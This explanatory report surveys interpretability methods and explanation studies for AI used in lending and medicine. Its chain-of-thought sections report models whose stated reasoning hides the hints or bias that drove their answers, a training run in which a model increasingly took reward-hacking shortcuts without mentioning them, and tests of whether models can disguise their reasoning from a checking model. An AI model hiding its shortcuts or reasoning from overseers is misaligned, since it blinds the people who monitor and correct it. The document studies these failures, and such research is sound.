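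That problem is relevant to the clinical experiments in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran them on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, because patching requires access to a model's internals, which GPT-4 doesn't offer. When they asked the model to describe typical patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. They recorded the activations for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them where the model was processing the name of the disease.

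Their measure, the rewrite score, is the share restored with certainty as the target:

Rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the word "Male" before the patch and p* is the probability after it. The score was highest at layer 18, in the middle of the network. At normal strength the patch didn't change the patient's gender, but when the researchers doubled the activations, every patient became a man and the rest of the description stayed much the same. Patching in activations from the word "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, worked at normal strength and raised the share of women among the model's colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%. Race was harder to change. The best results came from patching a window of up to 11 neighbouring layers at once, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

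Ahsan and colleagues then used patches to look for bias in a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often (± 2.2) with the female patch than with the male one. In a similar comparison on the same patients, it answered yes 8.25 points more often (± 5.8) with the patch for Black than with the one for white.

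Stating the patient's gender in the question produced a gap of 3.6 points, and stating race produced a gap of 4.3. For gender, patching revealed no more than changing the input did. For race, patching produced a gap almost twice as large, but that gap varied so much between the four wordings of the question that the difference may be noise.

### Splitting activations into features

Probes and patches work best when the researcher already has a concept in mind. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the concepts. They became popular because, as Anthropic (2023) explained, single neurons turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things.

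A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert the first network's activations into a long list of features, almost all of which are zero in any one case, and then to rebuild the activations from the few that aren't. Researchers name a feature by looking at the cases in which it is strongest.

The first thing to measure is how good the rebuilt activations are. Researchers can put them back into the original network and compare its performance with what it would be if they deleted those activations altogether. For language models they usually compare the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word:

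Share kept = (loss with deletion − loss with rebuilding) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

If the original loss is 2, deletion raises it to 10 and rebuilding brings it back to 2.4, the share kept is (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95%. The share is this high mostly because deletion does so much damage. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available usually made a language model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

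More recent work on medical images reports better figures, though on a different measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied large vision models that turn a scan into a list of numbers. The sparse autoencoders' features captured up to about 94% of the variation in those numbers (an R² of 0.941), and only ten features kept up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. It found that the new features, which another AI model named, were more likely than the original ones to have a single meaning.

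A radiologist could use a model's internal features to see that it had detected fluid around the lungs. But a feature can be present and clearly labeled without having affected the diagnosis, so a researcher would still have to remove it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### A mortgage model with equal approvals

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it makes a credit decision. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and had Google's open model Gemma-3-12B approve or deny each application. Both applications in a pair had identical finances, but one used a name associated with white Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans.

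The model approved 27.27% of the white-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favoring the white-named application and 10 the Black-named one. An ordinary audit, which compares outcomes, would find nothing wrong.

Inside the model, the average difference between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then dropped to about 8 in the last layer. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used steering, which adds a multiple of a difference to the activations instead of swapping them. They steered 32 approved white-named applications towards the Black-named ones. In some of the middle layers, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering in either direction rarely turned denials into approvals.

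Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the result probably isn't due only to changing the name. But those differences were also smaller, which would have made the intervention weaker.

Multiplying the average difference by 40 is a drastic intervention. The difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so the multiplied change was roughly 40%, far more than any change of name produces. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model treated anyone in the test unfairly, and the equal approval rates are better evidence on that question. But the experiment does show that the trained model still contained racial information that could change its decisions. A lender would want to know that before rewording its instructions to the model or training it further.

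Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers for this information with ready-made sparse autoencoders, but found no feature that was recognisably about race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. An auditor who read only the feature names would have been wrongly reassured.

None of these medical and credit studies tested a system that a hospital or lender was using to decide real cases. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models aren't standard as stand-alone credit models and usually do worse than established methods on tables of data. Researchers who do use them for credit often rely on familiar explanation methods. The 2025 review *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* includes LIME and SHAP among these.

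### How readable are single neurons?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that single neurons are mostly readable after all, which would make it unnecessary to translate them with an autoencoder. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to produce the early evidence that they weren't. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review.

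Cammarata thinks that many of the odd combinations of things a neuron detects in language models arise because its job expands from one idea to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

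Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output on a given occasion. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The texts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but it adds the same thing to the output each time. An auditor tracing a decision needs to know what a neuron did in one applicant's case, so what the neuron adds to the output is a more useful measure than the list of texts that activate it.

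The practical results are mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's workings as compactly as autoencoder features do. But Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

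*Media Monitor* also reports the critics' replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She expects neurons to be free of tightly packed concepts, but doesn't expect the same of the running list of numbers that a model's layers use to pass results to one another.

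Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, since Cammarata's figure is about single neurons and Hilton's is about the whole mechanism. Someone can understand every neuron and still not understand what the neurons do together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

The number of neurons involved also makes a decision hard to trace. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each had to keep. Larger models had to keep more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count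 rose with model size from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons for each word or part of a word. Many of those neurons would be irrelevant to whether a mortgage should be approved, but anyone tracing that decision would have to establish which ones.

### What the unexplained part can hide

Researchers can find a fault in a network without explaining all of it. One well-controlled patch can show that an applicant's ethnicity affected her score. Certifying that ethnicity played no part is much harder, because the effect could lie in whatever the researchers haven't explained. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* similarly argued that it is hard to certify a model as safe without knowing why it behaves as it does.

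A high average doesn't show that an individual decision can be traced. If ten features keep 87.8% of a medical model's performance, the missing 12.2% may be spread thinly over all patients or concentrated in those with a rare disease. Simulating neurons from the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues generated repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching those neurons off, but this figure doesn't measure how well the descriptions would work for one unusual applicant. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's original purpose included anticipating what models do in unexpected situations.

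The unexplained part of a score can also determine the outcome. If a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.7, an applicant who scores 0.8 is refused. But if the features that researchers can name account for only 0.65 of her score, she would have got the loan on those features alone. The unexplained 0.15 led to the refusal, so the lender couldn't honestly certify its reasons.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. A partial explanation can be enough for those tasks. A lender that has to explain an entire score is still better off with a points table, because its entries add up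 to the total.

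## Does a language model's stated reasoning match its decision?

A language model can write out its reasons in plain English, but they may have little to do with why it made its decision, so tracing may still be necessary. If the invented lender gave its files to a language model, the model might recommend refusing the applicant and write that her late payment and high card use together suggest financial strain. A loan officer could read this explanation in ten seconds, but those two facts might have had little effect on the model's recommendation.

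A model's stated reasoning is worth taking seriously if the model writes it before answering, as a chain of thought. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one step. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step, as a person does with pen and paper. The writing is therefore part of the calculation, whereas SHAP produces its chart after the calculation has finished.

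But the network also does a great deal of calculation between one word and the next, and none of it appears in the notes. A model can settle on an answer during that calculation and then write a plausible case for it. Reasons that a model writes after answering are even weaker evidence, because they can't have contributed to the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) cites two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that written reasoning can misrepresent why a model chose its answer. Researchers have since tested newer models in three main ways.

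### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, the researcher gives the model a hint about the answer and checks whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with an extra line at the top: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." The researcher picks C at random from the options the model didn't choose the first time. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

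Share acknowledged = switches to C where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to C

Suppose the model switches its answer on 50 of 200 questions and mentions the professor in 20 of those 50. The share is 20/50 = 40%. The other 150 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, and for some types of hint they mentioned it as little as 25% of the time.

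*Lie to Me* (2026) gives a higher overall figure, 69.7%, for a wider range of reasoning models. It also found that three of the models mentioned the hint almost exclusively in their reasoning, rather than in the answer they then gave the user.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
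| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A hospital that stored only the answers from one of these models would discard nearly all the evidence of what influenced those answers. The patient, who is likely to see only the answer, would have no sign of what influenced it.

Models were also less likely to mention hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a concern in medicine, where social pressure is routine. A referral containing the words "probable pneumonia" could influence a model much as the professor's opinion did, and the doctor reading the report would want to know whether the model had found evidence of pneumonia or only followed the referral.

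The percentages depend heavily on how the texts are graded. A Claude Sonnet model's grading gave the 69.7% figure, but a second method, which combined keyword matching with another language model, gave 82.6% for the same texts. On hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The rise from 25% to about 70% is therefore poor evidence that reasoning models have become more open since 2025. Searching for the hint's wording can also mislead, because a model can mention the professor without having relied on the professor.

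### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another test checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The researcher stops the model partway through its chain of thought and makes it answer immediately, or changes one of the written steps and lets it continue. For the lender, a researcher could change "she uses 85% of her limit" to "she uses 35% of her limit" in the reasoning without changing the application. If the model still recommends a refusal and still gives high card use as the reason, that sentence probably didn't produce the recommendation.

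An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. The model may have checked the wrong figure against the application and ignored it, as a careful loan officer would. Or the case may have been so clear that the first sentence of the reasoning was enough to decide it. If stopping the model halfway doesn't change the answer, the second half of the reasoning wasn't needed, but the first half could still be accurate.

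Probes can help compare a model's stated reasoning with its decision, because they measure the network's activations while it writes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes research from 2026 on "Reasoning Theater", in which probes showed that models had settled on an answer early but went on producing reasoning that would look to a reader as if they were still deciding.

### Changing one fact in the case

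In the third kind of test, the researcher changes a fact in the case rather than the model's reasoning, then compares how much the answers change with how often the model cites that fact. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Walk the Talk?* with a hiring question inspired by Turpin's study. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about their character and skills. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

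Their measure has three parts:

Causal effect of a fact = average, over its possible changes, of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

Stated effect of a fact = share of explanations that cite it, in the original and the changed cases

Faithfulness = correlation between the causal effects and the stated effects of all the facts in the case

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical. For the gender swap it is:

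0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

The explanations never cite gender, so its stated effect is 0. The example doesn't give causal effects for age or for traits and skills, but suppose they were 0.05 and 0.10, and the explanations cited age 67% of the time and traits and skills 84% of the time. The correlation between causal and stated effects across the three factors would be −0.95, close to the worst possible score of −1. Perfectly faithful explanations would score 1.

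Three facts are too few for a reliable correlation, and most real cases don't have many more. Matton and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to pool information across questions. They assumed that if gender affects a language model's answer to one question about job applicants, it will probably affect its answers to others too.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ambiguous questions about pairs of people, which Turpin's team had designed to bring out social bias. The models' explanations left out the influence of bias, as in the earlier work. They also left out the influence of the models' safety measures, an omission nobody had reported before on these questions. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, gave the most faithful explanations, so better models did not always explain their answers more faithfully. On medical questions, the explanations were sometimes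 misleading about which pieces of evidence had influenced the models' answers.

The method relies on another language model to rewrite the cases and to judge which facts each explanation cites, and both steps can introduce errors. It also assumes that one fact can change while the others stay the same. This is easy with two imaginary nurses, but in a hospital case, changing a pregnant patient's sex produces a patient who can't exist. Some altered loan applications have the same problem.

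### 150 medical questions

Bolla and colleagues used a simpler version on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Six models answered each question and named the clinical concepts behind their answers. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from each question and asked again.

Causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

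One question was about which finding a doctor would most likely make next in a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart instead of two. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, because the signs pointed to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. Its five stated reasons included the baby's facial features and her heart defect. Its answer stayed the same when the jaw and palate were deleted from the question, but switched to a sign of a blocked intestine when the heart defect was deleted. By this test, the model's answer depended on the heart defect but not on the facial features it had cited.

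Across all six models, only 23.3% of the concepts the models cited changed the answer. The share ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to about a third for a version of DeepSeek-R1. MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text, scored highest on the exam, with 87% correct, but its reasons were no more faithful than average.

The 23.3% doesn't mean that more than three-quarters of the reasons were false, because exam cases usually contain several signs of the same disease. If the heart defect alone is enough for the diagnosis, deleting the cleft palate won't change the answer even if the model took both into account. Deleting one reason at a time has the same limitation in credit scoring, where correcting one of two late payments may leave the penalty in place. A better test would also delete the concepts in pairs. Recording probabilities, as Matton and colleagues did, would help too, because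 a fact can make a diagnosis much less likely while still leaving it the most likely one.

In the study, correct answers had less faithful reasons (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. They may be right, but the scoring method would produce some of this gap anyway. A model that is unsure of a question will often change its answer no matter what the researcher deletes, and each change counts as proof that the deleted concept mattered. Models are also more often wrong when they are unsure, so wrong answers would tend to score higher. Models scored lower on questions they answered consistently (a correlation of −0.466), which fits both explanations equally well. Asking the unchanged question again and subtracting the changes that happen anyway would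 show how much of the effect is real.

If a hospital tries to avoid these problems by consulting two models, and the models agree on a diagnosis, it still learns very little about whether they agree on the evidence. Pairs of models in the study gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Different wording may account for part of the low overlap, since repeat runs of the same model overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

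Explaining a decision faithfully is also different from knowing what would change it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another clinical study, separates the two: a model may cite the facts that support its current answer but be unable to name a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate. For a refused borrower, recourse depends on the model's ability to name such a change.

Tests of this kind on loan decisions seem to be rare. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports a related test on alerts about possible money laundering. The test removed a critical piece of evidence and checked whether the language model's explanation changed accordingly. A model that looked up evidence before writing its explanation scored 0.57. When it also had to check its explanations against altered cases, the score rose to 0.76, and the share of cases in which it could name a change that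 would flip the decision rose from 0.41 to 0.58. A US lender would still be taking a risk if it pasted text from even the better system into an adverse action notice, which has to name the factors the lender actually used.

### What happens when developers train on the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) suggests that trying to fix unfaithful reasoning by penalising objectionable content in a model's chain of thought can backfire. The report analyses an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It tracks how often the model engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a high grade without doing the task properly, and whether the model mentioned doing so.

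Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

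The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But in another, comparable Google run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence about shortcuts in the first run.

Lenders and hospitals that penalise a model's bad reasoning may hide a problem without fixing it. Suppose a bank finds that its model's chain of thought sometimes refers to an applicant's ethnicity, and trains the model to stop. The references may disappear while ethnicity still influences the decisions, and the bank will then have lost its best warning of the bias. Rewarding explanations that doctors find convincing carries a similar risk. It is safer to leave the reasoning ungraded, so that it remains useful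 as evidence, and to train the model on its decisions, for instance by changing the names on applications and penalising any difference in outcome.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to focus on option C and generate a decent argument for it. The stated reasoning then omits where the idea came from, but the argument may still have led to the answer. Doctors' notes are incomplete in the same way, and hospitals find them useful.

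This defence is fair for much written reasoning, but not for the nurse example, where the explanation omitted the fact that mattered most and cited much the same facts when the preference moved to the other candidate. How serious an omission is depends on what the reader wants to find out. An engineer looking for faulty logic doesn't need the explanation to mention the professor, but someone checking for discrimination needs it to mention gender.

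Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is more faithful when the model can't do the task without it, according to METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult science problem in one subject while making its reasoning look as if it concerned another. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to do this without being caught by a second model that was checking for it, presumably because they needed to write down the real working. Hashim reports that reading a model's reasoning also helped OpenAI catch misbehaviour during training.

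High-stakes decisions vary widely in how many steps of reasoning they require. Working out a family's benefits from four payslips, two addresses and a change of custody takes many steps, and a model that gets the right amount has probably done much of the calculation in its written reasoning. Choosing between two CVs takes so few that a capable model can form a preference in a single step and then write reasons that played no part in it. A model's stated reasons therefore deserve the least trust in the kind of judgement where bias is most likely.

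Models also need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some design changes let a model do more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

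OpenAI's Astra model caused alarm in September 2026 after a report that it used a design called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. But a hospital that tests one model's explanations can't assume the result will hold for the model that replaces it.

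Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests using hints, cuts and changed facts measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. Strictly speaking, this is correct, and finding the mechanism would require internal tracing, which is still laborious. But testing consistency is enough for many purposes. If swapping the candidates' genders reverses a hiring decision and the explanation never mentions gender, the employer has a problem whatever the internal mechanism.

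### Checking sources and confidence

It is easier to check whether the factual claims in a model's text come from the documents it had than to check whether the text is faithful. The auditing tool by Lucas and colleagues includes a test that splits an answer into individual claims and looks for support for each in the documents that the system retrieved. If a model writes that an applicant earns €1,900 a month, for example, those documents should include a payslip with that figure. Two companion tests check whether the retrieved documents were relevant to the question and whether the answer addressed it.

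The tool's name for the first of these tests, "faithfulness", is confusing because it means faithfulness to the documents, not to the model's decision. Every claim in a refusal letter could be true and traceable even if the model had based the refusal on the applicant's name. Source tracing is still useful because it catches invented facts, which an applicant can dispute.

The other property is confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word it writes, and Lucas and colleagues display these probabilities so that an auditor can see where the model was unsure. A low probability can be a sign of an invented fact, but it may only mean that the sentence could be phrased well in several ways.

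A model's output can also include a confidence level, which an auditor can check against outcomes. If the confidence levels are accurate, about 85 in every 100 answers given with 85% confidence should be right. A single case can't show whether they are accurate, but it can give reason for doubt. In the case of the newborn girl, GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 85 out of 100. When the researchers reworded the question three times without changing the medical details, its answer changed for one of the three versions.

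## Do explanations help people judge decisions?

An accurate explanation of an AI's decision may not help people judge it. A loan officer could fully understand the explanation and still accept a recommendation she should have rejected. Researchers test for this by asking people to judge decisions, some of them wrong, with different explanations or none. They often find that explanations make people somewhat more willing to accept good advice but do little to help them reject bad advice.

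### Testing what people understood

One measure is simulation error, the distance between the model's output and a person's prediction of it. Suppose the invented lender publishes the Shapley values for its refused applicant: 20 points for late payment, 20 for high card use and 25 for a short history. To predict the score of someone with only a late payment and a short history, a reader would probably add 20 and 25 to the starting score of 10 and get 55. The real score is 35, so the simulation error is 20 points, and the reader expects the lender to refuse a loan that it approves.

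Someone who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. To test this, researchers include cases where the model makes a known mistake and record how often people reject or correct its answer.

People should rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten of them used an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which people decide, see the model's advice, and then decide again. It gives two rates:

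Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Ideally, both are 100%. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 files and then sees the model's recommendations. In 20 files she was wrong and the model is right, and she switches in 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In ten files she was right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer in only four, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She has corrected 15 mistakes and made six new ones, so her accuracy has risen by nine percentage points, although she gave up most of the correct answers that differed from the model's. Accuracy was still one of the most common measures in the review, appearing in 16 of the 22 experiments.

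Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the system or how helpful they found the explanation. These ratings are easy to collect but a poor substitute for watching what people do. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, which doesn't show that they can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real job, such as radiologists reading scans. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy, such as the number of rules in a list or an explanation's comprehensiveness. Most research on reliance is human-grounded. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people and seven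 used a simulated AI system.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, published at a conference in 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its weights or didn't.

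The model with two facts and visible weights was the easiest for people to predict, but they followed it no more closely than the eight-fact model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better, on average, by copying either model's prices than by adjusting them.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

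Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In one follow-up, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In another, with 800 people, it disappeared among those who saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, but remained among those who didn't. Anchoring may also have contributed in the original experiment, where people had to guess the model's price before giving their own. It can't be the whole explanation, because people in the second follow-up didn't make that guess, and those who saw no warning still did worse with visible weights.

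Measuring the two rates above requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, and these results suggest that committing first makes people more alert. A doctor who finds the AI's diagnosis already on the screen may therefore rely on it less carefully than the doctors in experiments do.

Visible weights were very useful to people who were looking for errors and had time to do it. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail. The findings are therefore not a general argument against readable models.

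### The FCA's credit card experiment

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, *Credit where credit is due*, February 2025). Each participant imagined being five credit card applicants in turn, and accepted or challenged each decision. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

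One acceptance and one rejection were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful rejections:

- In one, the algorithm's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant's profile did not.
- In another, the algorithm looked only at recent debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low card use.
- In the last, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

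The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four explanations, each a table in simple language. The data list showed every fact available to the algorithm, including any it hadn't used, with its source and the average for past applicants. The features explanation showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. A combined version added sources and averages to the features explanation. The last version also stated the algorithm's exact rule. For the application that the algorithm correctly accepted, the rule was in effect to accept anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months, according to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025).

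The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for the data list, and the difference from it in percentage points for the other explanations.

| | Data list | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
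| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| *Confident they could challenge an error* | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People shown the data list were slightly worse at spotting wrong data than those shown the features explanation, but much more willing to challenge flawed logic. The groups that were shown some of the algorithm's logic felt more confident but judged worse. They were also 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to name the fact that mattered most to the algorithm, because the data list didn't show which fact that was. The data-list group did best on a question about the algorithm's role in the decision, though only 46% answered correctly.

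Belton and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. A wrong entry may be easier to find in a shorter table, and people who see how an algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic instead of whether the logic makes sense. The effect of adding the rule supports the second explanation. Adding it to the combined version lowered correct judgements by 12 points when the algorithm had relied on one fact, and by five when it had ignored relevant facts.

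The overall ranking depends on how common each kind of error is. Compared with the data list, the features explanation scored two points higher on wrong data and an average of 8.5 points lower on the two kinds of flawed logic. It would score higher overall if wrong data were more than about four times as common as flawed logic. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

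The correct answer was also less obvious for flawed logic than for wrong data. Belton and colleagues counted a rejection as wrong if they themselves predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant who thought a recent debt collection account was a good reason to refuse a rich applicant was marked wrong, though many lenders might agree with that participant. Some of the 18-point drop may therefore have occurred because participants read the lender's rule and found it reasonable. That would still worry a regulator that wants customers to challenge bad rules.

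A US adverse action notice resembles the features explanation more than the data list, because it names only the main factors. If the results carry over, such notices are better for spotting errors in a credit file than for spotting a badly designed model.

### Doctors and biased predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians rather than online volunteers in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

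| AI model | Change in accuracy, predictions alone | Change in accuracy, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Physician's Weekly (2023) reported these figures, which are changes from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model. Accuracy fell further without the explanations, so there is no sign that they caused the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations in a passage about the "counterproductive effects of transparency itself", which the study doesn't support.

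Explanations can also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

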